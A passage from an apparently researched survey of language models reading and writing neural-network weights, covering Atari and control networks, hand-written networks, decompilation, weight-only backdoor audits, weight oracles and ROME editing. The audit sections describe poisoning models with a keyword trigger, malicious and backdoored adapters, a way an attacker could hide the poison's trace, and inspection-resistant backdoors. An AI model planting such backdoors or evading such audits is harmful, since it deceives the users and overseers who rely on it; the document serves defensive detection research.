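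For Pong and Breakout, Claude used the weights to find the important bytes, which had unusually large outgoing weights, and then recalled what those bytes hold. Researchers have published maps of Atari memory, which list byte 99 in Breakout, for example, as the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 as its vertical position. Kundu calculated the sizes of the weights himself and found that Claude had identified almost exactly the right bytes. Claude's labels also matched the published maps, and 18 of the 30 responses (including those on control networks) explicitly cited a known memory layout. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes just as well but did not recall a map that fitted them.

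Freeway needed less memory. The player guides a chicken up the screen across a road, and Claude noticed that the output layer gives every action that includes "up" a positive bias. This supports a small but real prediction about behaviour, that the network favours moving up before it receives any input.

Kundu's other test used four standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), rocking a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). These have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would reveal the problem, so he padded all four to the same size with always-zero inputs and spare actions. His first version had 8 inputs and 4 actions, which turned out to be LunarLander's size. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and it was no less confident when wrong (about 0.82) than when right.

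The second version had 10 inputs and 5 actions, a size that none of the four problems has. In 21 of 28 attempts, Claude recalled a less well-known benchmark of that size, a multi-agent game called simple_adversary, and wrongly gave it as the answer. Only the other seven responses mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven named the right problem.

The weights on an input that is always zero get no gradient, so they keep their initial values. This fact produces the heatmaps and also makes it possible to notice padding. PPO programs often start a layer with rows of weights that are exactly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. Training disturbs this orthogonality only for the inputs that carry information. One response used this argument to count six live inputs and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which does have six.

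The correct responses used between 5,600 and 28,800 tokens, while a typical wrong one used about 2,000, so Claude may simply have been right when it happened to think for longer. The result therefore does not establish that a hint about padding would have corrected the other 21 answers. It does show that Claude could sometimes read these weights but usually didn't, because it had already inferred an answer from the network's size.

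### Accurate arithmetic, remembered names

Image networks gave the same mixture. Kundu trained three small diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, to draw filled circles, squares or triangles. In 11 of 21 attempts, including all seven on the circle model, Claude said the model drew handwritten digits. In one of its responses, Claude noted units that seemed to trace a ring of varying size but still answered "digits". Small grey images of digits are a very common subject for models like these, and Claude apparently trusted that more than the ring.

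Ahmed examined the split between calculation and memory more closely, using image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 was given all the weights as text and had no tools. Its arithmetic was often impressive. For example, it worked out from the normalisation layers that Ahmed had stopped training one network after three updates. These layers keep a running estimate of the variance of their inputs, which starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each update. If the data add little, three updates leave 0.9³ = 0.729, and Claude found values close to that.

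Claude's account of what the networks recognise was much less reliable. In the CIFAR-10 network whose vehicle classes Ahmed had moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Claude correctly found that these four outputs belong together. But it named them according to the standard CIFAR-10 order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it labelled the automobile and truck outputs "deer" and "horse". Claude also said, with 70% confidence, that a network which classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy was recognising photographs of animals. It correctly found a "dark green" feature that favours one output, but it called that output "frog", although the feature responds most to trees.

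The shape of the network can't explain all of these answers. For networks trained on Japanese characters, the prompt described the input as colour images and was otherwise the same as for CIFAR-10. Claude still recognised greyscale strokes, but it called the characters digits. So the weights constrain Claude's answer, and Claude fills in what they don't determine from memory. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the reordered outputs, so the individual errors are better evidence than any error rate calculated from them.

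### A control that changes the function

None of these tests shows whether a reader ever works through a network's computation. It might instead use fingerprints, which are regularities in the weights, such as the typical size of a layer's weights, that correlate with certain behaviour. Reordering the hidden units can't distinguish these possibilities, because it preserves both the function and the fingerprints. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Girish Kumar and Najan, 2026) proposes an edit that changes the function but preserves many of the fingerprints.

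Take the earlier example of a network with two hidden neurons:

y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1·ReLU(4x₁ + x₂).

As before, the input (3, 1) gives y = 3 + 13 = 16. Now swap only the outgoing weights:

y = 1·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ + x₂).

The first layer is unchanged and the last layer still contains a 1 and a 3, but y is now 1 + 39 = 40. Any summary of a single layer that ignores neuron order has the same value as before, so a reader who relies on such summaries should still answer 16. A reader who computes y should answer 40.

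The test is informative only if someone could have done well on the original network with the summaries alone. Otherwise, we already know that a successful reader isn't using them. Girish Kumar and Najan also require that the edit have a specific effect, so that a reader can't predict it by assuming some random swap, and that we know which model gave the answers.

None of the ordinary settings tested met all these conditions. For 60 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, summaries of the weights helped predict each network's overall accuracy, as long as the predictor had seen similar networks. But the effect of a random swap had a correlation of 0.975 with the effect of the chosen one, so the effect was not specific to the chosen swap. For individual images, the effect was specific, but the summaries no longer predicted anything useful.

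They therefore built networks in which a fingerprint works by design. Each had 4 inputs, 8 hidden neurons, 3 classes and 67 weights, and each neuron voted for a class that one could infer from its incoming weights. A simple rule based on this got 95% of the original answers right without using information about which outgoing weights belonged to which neuron. After the swap, Qwen3.8-27B gave the new network's answer on 90.6% of the changed inputs and the old answer on 1.0%. In a preregistered repeat with fresh networks, the figures were 87.5% and 0%. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the new answer 77% of the time and the old one 4%.

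This is fairly strong evidence that language models can predict the output of a very small network by calculating it. Qwen needed about 25,000 tokens for each prompt, which asked about four inputs. When the experimenters switched off its reasoning, it did no better with the weights than without them. We can't infer much from this about how Astra names games, though, because a network with 67 weights is small enough to work through in writing, so a reader doesn't need shortcuts. Girish Kumar and Najan didn't observe a language model using a fingerprint, and they don't claim that readers of larger, ordinarily trained networks avoid using fingerprints.

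### Writing a rule as weights

In the writing experiments, a model receives a game's rules and source code and must reply with the weights of a network that plays it. The model has no tools and cannot test the network. Astra's Breakout network scored 517 in the original study, and its networks in the replication by Goworek and colleagues scored 514, 550 and 307.

Memory does not explain Astra's results on altered versions of Breakout. Its networks for the mirrored and upside-down versions both averaged 515, while the network it had written for the normal game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0.0 on the upside-down one.

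The 517-point network's weights are very different from those of a trained network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, and these large values make units behave like switches. PPO gives nearly every weight a non-zero value, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

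A simplified example shows how. Suppose the network already knows the column b where the ball will land and the column p where the paddle is, each from 0 to 9. Each column has its own input, which is 1 for the right column and 0 for the others. We want a unit that expresses the rule "the ball will land to the right of the paddle". Let the weight from the ball's column c be 100c, let the weight from the paddle's column c be −100c, and let the bias be −50. With tanh as the non-linear function, the unit's value is

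tanh(100·(b − p) − 50).

If the ball will land in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, the total is 700 − 400 − 50 = 250, and tanh(250) is effectively 1. If both are in column 4, the total is −50 and the unit gives effectively −1. Since b and p are whole numbers, the total is never between −50 and 50, so the unit is always fully on or off.

A mirror-image unit detects whether the ball will land to the left of the paddle. The output layer can use the right-hand unit as the score for "move right", the left-hand unit as the score for "move left", and 0 as the score for "stay". With the ball in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, these scores are 1, −1 and 0, so the network moves right. With both in column 4, they are −1, −1 and 0, so it stays. The same kind of unit detects whether the ball is moving right if it compares the ball's position with its position in the previous frame instead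 of with the paddle's position.

Dividing all the weights into the unit by 1,000 would give tanh(0.25) = 0.24 when the ball is three columns away and tanh(0.05) = 0.05 when it is one column away. This tiny network would still choose the same moves. But in a trained network many such units feed into each score, so a reader has to add up all their partial values to work out the move, whereas they could replace a switch with an "if" statement.

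In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights that carry them out. They built it so that interpretability researchers could test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute. Astra and Claude do something similar without a compiler, by deciding what each unit should compute and then choosing the weights.

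Results from earlier models support this account. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, models wrote good Python programs about a generation before they wrote good networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The new skill is therefore mostly translating programs into networks.

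### Turning a network back into a program

If a written network is a translated program, someone should be able to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra the weights of Astra's Breakout network, along with the game's rules and source code. Each model had to work separately to write a Python program that chooses the same moves as the network. They could analyse the weights in Python but were told not to run the network, or any layer of it, on any input. Nothing prevented them from doing so, but another agent checked afterwards that neither had.

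Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models described the mechanism the same way, and their description matched Astra's design notes. Two units in the first layer detect the ball's direction, and four more compute the column it will reach, allowing for bounces off the side walls. The second layer steers the paddle to that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, because the network doesn't use them.

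The two models succeeded even when the team told them nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 recognised the ball, its trail and the paddle. The programs predict the network's move in many thousands of situations, using an explanation that a person can check.

A network doesn't have to play well to be easy to decompile. The team repeated the test on Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The decompiled programs reproduced the networks' moves in every tested state, including the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol could also decompile Astra's network, although it can't write a good Breakout network itself. But language models had written all four networks. Repeating the test on a PPO-trained Breakout network would show how much the success depends on the model doing the decompiling and how much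 on the tidiness of the weights. Astra had trouble with the mechanics of the three new games, which suggests that tidiness matters a great deal, although Astra had no Python in that experiment.

We can test some written networks on more than a sample of states. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) presents ten networks written weight by weight without training data. It proves that six of them play correctly in every position that can arise (up to 104,399), and it checks two more against independently computed tables of chess endgames. The proofs go through every position, so the game must be small, but the network doesn't have to be readable.

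### How good are the written networks?

The original study compared Astra's networks with PPO networks of the same architecture, which had trained for 100 million or 500 million steps. These are the scores that Kundu lists from it, together with the replication by Goworek and colleagues:

| Game | Astra, original | Astra, replication | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
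| Breakout | 517.4 | 457 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 26 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 66 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra leads the longer-trained networks in the original study only on Breakout, where the baseline is probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kong and colleagues in which a carefully tuned PPO agent scored 679 on the same game. The set-ups may differ, so that score doesn't directly show that PPO beats Astra. Still, the baseline's score of 25 after 500 million steps reflects how the team configured PPO more than what training can achieve.

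Kundu's comparison has a similar weakness. Claude's written networks beat PPO networks on four of five tasks, but those PPO networks had trained for only 100,000 steps, while his full training runs lasted at least 5 million. He also found that each written network implements a textbook controller. The one for CartPole, for example, takes a weighted sum of the pole's angle and speed and pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling. Control engineers found this rule long ago, though writing it as weights takes skill.

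Handwritten digits are a harder test, because nobody has a short list of rules for recognising them. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies the 28 × 28 images of MNIST, a standard collection of digits, without showing it any images. Its three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% right, an average of 50%. Guessing would get 10%. Each network had a first layer of crude ink detectors for strokes, loops and regions, and a second layer that matched the detectors' outputs against several imagined versions of each digit. The networks did well on 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

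A network of the same architecture that learned from 60,000 training images reached 97%. A much simpler method reached 82%. It averages all the training images of each digit and assigns a new image to the nearest average. If x is the image and mₖ is the average for digit k, the nearest average is the one with the largest value of

mₖ · x − ½ mₖ · mₖ,

which is just one layer of weights and biases. So a network that gets 82% is easy to write for anyone who knows the ten averages. Astra had to rely on a general idea of what digits look like, and much of the gap below 82% may come from the missing data rather than from any difficulty with writing weights. The remaining distance to 97% is harder to explain away, since it depends on many small regularities that people have never managed to put into words.

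When the team asked Astra for networks that read digits rotated by 90 degrees, the networks again averaged 49% on those digits but scored only about 20% on upright ones. This shows that Astra wasn't reproducing a published digit network.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about writing weights, using unpublished games. Given a game's mechanics, the strongest language models could write networks that play new levels. These networks generalised better than the same network trained on the levels the language models had seen, because the source code contains rules that don't appear in those few levels. The study also rebuilt 21 language-task transformers from an earlier demonstration of weight writing. In these transformers, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two, which are the numbers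 a programmer would choose.

One reason to use a network instead of a program is that training can improve it further. The written networks in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* lacked this advantage. A single standard PPO update removed most of one network's success, even when its weights were robust to random noise, and the architectures failed to learn the games when trained from scratch.

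## Auditing language models from their weights alone

Someone who downloads a language model may want to know whether it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a test prompt happens to contain the trigger. The weights must contain whatever produces the behaviour, so reading them might reveal the backdoor without the trigger. According to Goworek and colleagues, the original post on weight-space programming listed such audits as its first possible application but did not test any model for backdoors.

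### Picking out the poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues ran that test on language models with 190 million weights each, built on the architecture of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text mixed with poisoned documents, in which gibberish follows the keyword "SUDO" (written in angle brackets). The second model learned to produce gibberish whenever the keyword appears. They made a third model by training the first one a little longer on poisoned examples.

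In each run, GPT-6 Astra was given the weights of the clean model and one poisoned model as plain text and had to identify the poisoned one without running code. It can't have read more than a small part of the weights, because two such models come to roughly a billion tokens at about three tokens per number. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, had read about 10 million tokens when it reached its limit of 300 turns.

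The team also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two were harmless personas, one that explains everything as if to a child and one that is gloomy and reluctant to help. The other two were malicious personas, one that always lies and one that runs a scam. Astra received the base model with one harmless adapter and one malicious one, and had to identify the malicious one. In a harder version, it had to tell a harmless adapter from one with a backdoor that, once a keyword appears, either inserts malicious links or refuses all requests.

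| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Expected from guessing | Chance of guessing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 16 | 1.0% |
| Backdoored adapter, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 16 | 89% |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 16 | 43% |

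The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well as Astra by tossing a coin for each answer. For 7 of 10, this is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 17%, so that result is no real evidence of skill. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the model that had been poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. A guesser would do at least that well about once in 2,000 tries. Qwen3.8-27B did no better than guessing on the model poisoned after training (8 of 21) or on the malicious adapters (14 of 32).

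These percentages overstate the evidence because they treat each run as a new test. All ten runs on the model poisoned throughout training used the same pair of models. For example, a reader who always picks the model with the larger embeddings would score either 10 or 0 on that pair. The 10 of 10 shows that Astra's answer was consistent, but we have to look at its reasons to know whether the answer depended on the poison.

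The same problem affects the score of 23 out of 32, because the four adapters make only four pairs of one harmless and one malicious adapter. If someone ranked the four by a property unrelated to malice, a third of the possible rankings would get at least three of the four pairs right. Astra may have done something like this, since its reasons were mostly that harmless adapters tend to be largest in the later attention layers and that they change the style of language. Its score is probably better than chance on these adapters, but it is weak evidence that Astra could recognise a malicious adapter it hadn't seen.

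### What Astra noticed

On the model poisoned throughout training, Astra's reason was always that training had clearly changed the embedding rows of some reserved tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text. In the clean model, those rows still looked like random starting values. An embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the training text, just as a game network's first-layer weights change only for squares where something appeared.

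Astra concluded that the reserved tokens were the trigger, but the changed rows probably come from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary, reserved tokens included. Astra had therefore found a real effect of the poisoning, which makes the 10 of 10 more convincing than the count alone. But a changed row shows only that the token occurred in training, not what came before it. The keyword's own pieces probably occur in ordinary text, so their rows would look trained in both models. An attacker could also remove the clue by making the gibberish out of common words.

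The model poisoned afterwards had no such clue. It is the clean model plus small changes spread across all the weights. Astra described the two as "related checkpoints" and could rarely say which came later. Astra mostly pointed to the output layer's weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early, but the model actually writes gibberish.

Claiming that two models differ requires different evidence from claiming that one of them will write gibberish after "SUDO". One odd row in a table can support the first claim. To support the second, a reader has to find the right sequence of tokens and trace it through the heads and MLPs of every layer to the logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token triggers. Astra never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter does, even when it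 chose correctly.

Astra also had help that an auditor often lacks, namely a clean model for comparison and the information that exactly one of the two was poisoned. The tests therefore don't measure how often Astra would label a clean model as poisoned, which matters a great deal when most models are clean.

### Looking for a known behaviour

A reader's task is easier when it knows what behaviour to look for. For their sycophancy experiments, the MIT team and Kundu each fine-tuned pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, making one model in each pair a sycophant. The results from the weights alone seem to conflict. By Kundu's account, Astra was right in none of its four attempts from the weights alone, but picked the sycophant in all three pairs once it could inspect attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all six attempts from the weights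 alone and in all six with an attention tool.

Kundu trained both models of each pair on the same questions in the same order. Every prompt included a tentative suggestion from the user, and only the target answers differed. On 462 test questions, the sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the honest models accepted a wrong suggestion in 16–23% of cases. Claude could analyse about 100 million weights per model in Python but could not run either model on any input.

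Claude first found that it could not identify the sycophant from the size of the differences. It then reasoned that a sycophant needs to read the answer label the user suggests (such as "B" or "3") and repeat it. For each head, Claude combined the OV product with the embedding table, as in the search for copying heads, and measured how strongly the head copies answer labels compared with random tokens. Late heads in one model copied the labels much more strongly, so Claude named that model as the sycophant. Its confidence was only 0.70 to 0.75, because an honest model also has to output a label.

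This method needs the embedding table and a list of which row belongs to which token, and Kundu supplied both. The original post doesn't say whether Astra had them. One of Astra's answers mentions changes to output weights, which suggests it had at least the output layer. The two teams also used different readers and trained their own pairs of models. Kundu's pairs may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because his honest models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Claude therefore had to distinguish models that copied the user from models that didn't, rather than flattery from good judgement.

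The conflict looks sharper than it is because the samples are small. Guessing would get four out of four wrong 6% of the time. If Astra wasn't unlucky, it may have found a real difference between the models and attributed it to the wrong one. Claude's six correct answers come from three pairs, and it named the same head in both attempts on each pair. Kundu therefore also counts the result as three out of three, which guessing would match 12.5% of the time. The 12.5% figure also applies to Astra's three pairs with the attention tool.

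The attention tool did help Claude locate the behaviour in the network. Kundu checked the heads that Claude named against 200 new prompts. A head passed if its attention to the user's suggestion was at least twice as high in the sycophant as in the honest model, and at least 0.10 higher. All six heads named with the tool passed, and each ranked first or second among its model's 72 heads. None of the six named from weights alone passed. Those heads put about 0.08 of their attention on the suggestion in the sycophants and 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest models. The test is somewhat unfair to them, because Claude chose them for what they copy rather than where they attend, and Kundu did not test the copying claim by switching heads off. Claude's reading of the weights identified the right model but did not establish how that model produces the behaviour.

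### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models, but researchers can also train a model specifically to read weights. Atkinson describes earlier work on such "meta-models", most of which predicted a network's training settings or its test performance. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read another network's weights and answer questions about them in words.

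Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion weights, takes as input the weights of tiny transformers. Each transformer has one layer, two heads, 16 neurons and about 2,000 weights (not counting embeddings), and sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. A learned matrix turns every row of the transformer's weights into a vector of the size Qwen normally uses for a word, and a label added to the vector identifies which of the transformer's matrices the row came from. Qwen receives these vectors in place of ordinary text.

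Kabra and colleagues began with simulation, in which the reader has to predict the small network's output for a given input. Qwen learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, though its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing for about 2,000 training steps before jumping to 92%. It failed when it had to work through a whole MLP layer at once. The layer computes

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h),

where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and Qwen's accuracy stopped at 45%. A classifier that sees only h and ignores the MLP's weights also gets 45%, because the layer adds its result to h instead of replacing it. Qwen had learned to take this shortcut.

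The solution was to split the work between Qwen and ordinary code. For each forward pass of the small network, Qwen runs five times and does one set of multiplications per run. The code handles normalisation, non-linear functions and additions, and puts the steps together, which Qwen could not learn to do. Qwen then predicted 99.0% of outputs correctly on networks it hadn't seen. It did read the weights, but the method amounts to running the small network with far more compute than the network needs.

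For auditing, the team trained Qwen to answer 17 types of question about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or how large its value and output matrices are. The training set had about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate defects but none with a backdoor. The team then tested Qwen on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks and combined its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score. For standard backdoors with the trigger in the first position, the AUC (the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one) averaged 0.93 over five runs. Across four kinds of backdoor, it was 0.81.

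| Kind of backdoor | Fixed formula | Trained reader | Reader that first learned to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Trigger in first position, weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The fixed formula combines a few statistics of the value and output matrices. It does slightly better than the trained reader on the standard backdoor, where the attention head has to carry a strong signal from the first position to the last. When the trigger is already in the last position, the signal can go through the MLP instead, and the formula does little better than guessing. The trained reader remains useful when the attack changes.

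Surprisingly, the reader did worse overall when it first learned to simulate networks, with an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.81. It got better at detecting the standard backdoor but became nearly useless on two of the others. The audit questions are mostly about statistics such as the size of a matrix, and calculating a network's output doesn't help much with those. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their reader detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than their mechanism. It missed one backdoored network whose weights had barely changed. That network scored −56.5, slightly less suspicious than a typical clean network at −55.5.

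The claim that the reader had never seen a backdoor also needs qualification, because one of the training defects made a network choose a particular class whenever a certain token appeared at any position. This is close to a backdoor, as the team notes, although nobody planted it as an attack.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. At the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors, the reader also flags 20% of clean networks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks have a backdoor. The reader would flag about 9 of those and 198 clean ones, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be correct. Network size is another obstacle, because the number of inputs to the reader grows with the number of weights. The team expects this approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights unless the weights can be compressed.

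### Putting adapters in a standard form

People share large numbers of LoRA adapters with little documentation. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by adding a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. As with the query and key matrices, many different pairs give the same product. For example, B = (3, 4) as a column and A = (2, 0) as a row give

BA = [6 0; 8 0],

and so do B = (6, 8) and A = (1, 0). A reader trained on the raw numbers would have to learn that these two adapters are identical.

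Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before any learning begins. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms

BA = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each vₖ is an input direction of length 1, uₖ is the output direction it leads to, and the singular value σₖ is the strength of the connection. The example has one term, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 10, whichever pair we start from. Reversing both u and v leaves the term unchanged, so we choose the sign by a fixed convention.

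The full product BA can be very large, so Han and colleagues calculate the terms without forming it. They write B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA. If the adapter has rank 8, so that B has eight columns, this matrix is only 8 × 8, even if BA has millions of entries. A transformer then receives each term as a token, combines the terms for each adapted matrix, combines the results across matrices, and learns to predict facts about the adapter.

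The language adapters all modify Llama-3.2-3B, and the image adapters all modify Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator. The team split each collection into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Predictions of an adapter's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, correlated at 0.99 with the measured scores and were off by 0.32 percentage points on average. An ordinary image-recognition network that read the raw B and A matrices reached a correlation of 0.89, so the standard form helps, but much of the information is accessible without it.

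The method was much less reliable at identifying what data an adapter had been trained on. It predicted which facial attributes were in an image adapter's training pictures with an AUC of 0.90, but the AUC fell to 0.74 for traits of birds and 0.61 for the emotions in a language adapter's training text. Han and colleagues also used the reader trained on ARC-Easy scores to search for adapters trained on the same task as a given one. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, it scored 99 for a harder version of the science questions but 25 for school mathematics, where comparing the raw weights scored 33.

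All of these tests used new adapters for a familiar base model, so they don't show that the reader would work on another model. The very accurate score predictions also give little information about individual responses, since two adapters can both get 80% on a test and disagree on up to 40% of the questions.

### What singular values alone can predict

Some methods use the singular values and ignore the directions. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, fits a curve to the distribution of squared singular values in each layer and uses the curve's shape to estimate how well the layer has been trained. Within a family of similar models, averages of such measures tend to track overall quality. In a related 2020 result cited by Kabra and colleagues, Unterthiner and colleagues used simple weight statistics to account for at least 98% of the variation in the performance of small networks.

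A two-by-two example shows why these statistics can't predict responses. The matrices

[2 0; 0 1] and [0 2; 1 0]

both have singular values 2 and 1. For the input (1, 0), however, the first gives (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). If the two coordinates stand for "yes" and "no", one matrix repeats the answer and the other reverses it. Any statistic based only on singular values is the same for both.

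Singular values may still help someone decide which layer to examine. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* uses a signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from each layer's weights, to choose the layer where an edit should reduce sycophancy. This would be useful to someone who already knows which behaviour to change, but the ratio doesn't predict how the model will answer a particular user.

### What running the model adds

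Methods that read activations have an advantage over methods that read weights, because the model has already done the calculation for a particular input. For example, Anthropic's *activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the oracle could recover a secret word from the activations of a model that hinted at the word but never stated it. But these methods require running the model on a suitable prompt, and a backdoor may leave no useful trace in the activations until the prompt contains the trigger.

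The term "neural topology" can obscure whether a graph describes a model's weights or its activity. In some research, it means a graph that connects neurons whose activations rise and fall together while the model reads text. A small predictor trained on such graphs, called a probe, can then estimate how well the model predicts that text. Two neurons may be strongly connected in this graph because both respond to the same earlier signal, even if no weight connects them directly. An auditor can work out the weight topology from the file alone, but needs forward passes to build the activity graph, which may change with the text.

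Combining weights with activations can be more practical than using weights alone. *Watch the Weights (2025)* presents WeightWatch, a method that starts by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. The strongest singular directions of the difference correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. An operator can then run the model and detect when these behaviours are active by monitoring how closely its activations line up with those directions. *Watch the Weights* reports that this stopped up to 100% of attacks that used a backdoor to bypass safety training, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%.

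Forward passes can even reveal a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. When given the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the text used to poison it. These fragments can include the trigger, which greatly narrows the search. Astra had no access to this kind of evidence in the Turing audits. Running such a scanner on the same poisoned models would provide a useful comparison.

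### Backdoors designed to resist inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of model can contain planted backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024), whose work Kabra and colleagues discuss, built backdoors into language models that no efficient method can trigger without the secret input. Searching for the trigger by running the model would therefore fail, but the backdoor's circuit might still look unusual to someone inspecting the weights.

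Neither result explains why Astra couldn't describe the poisoned models in the Turing audits. Goworek and colleagues planted their backdoors by ordinary training on poisoned text, without any cryptographic construction, so a better reader might still find the trigger.

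## Changing a stored fact with a rank-one edit

An auditor who finds where a model stores something might also be able to change it there. Facts are a convenient test case because it is easy to specify a change and check whether it worked. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can, for example, make a model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing one matrix in one layer. A person chooses the fact, and a formula computes the edit. ROME targets a single subject, unlike edits that add or remove a behavioural direction.

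### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer adds B · σ(A · x) to the residual vector x. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that such a layer works as a memory. In Meng's version of this idea, σ(A · x), which holds one number per neuron, is a key, and B turns the key into a value, the vector that the layer writes. ROME changes only B. We will call this matrix W, the key k and the value v, so that Wk is what the memory returns for k. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the K and V matrices of attention heads.)

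One matrix can store several pairs. If k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, then W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂. If the keys overlap, each one also retrieves some of the other's value. A layer that stores more facts than it has neurons can't keep all the keys perpendicular, as with superposition generally.

### Choosing the place by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the prompt unchanged and record all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one recorded vector at one token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information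 the answer depends on.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

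Individual facts can differ from these averages. For example, the model's prediction that Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters are in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric".

### Deriving the update

ROME needs a key, a value and some information about the layer's other keys. To get the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random openings, then average the layer's keys at the last token of the name. They find the value, a vector v, by gradient descent with the model's weights held fixed. They optimize v to make the new answer likely when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing the predictions after "The Space Needle is a". They get the information about other keys by running the model on Wikipedia text. ROME edits the weights, but computing the edit requires forward passes and gradients as well as the weights.

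The rest is algebra. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V the values that belong to them. ROME assumes that training has made W the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies

W KKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix W′ should keep this error as small as possible while satisfying W′k = v exactly. The standard method for such a problem introduces an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce the condition, and gives

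W′ KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

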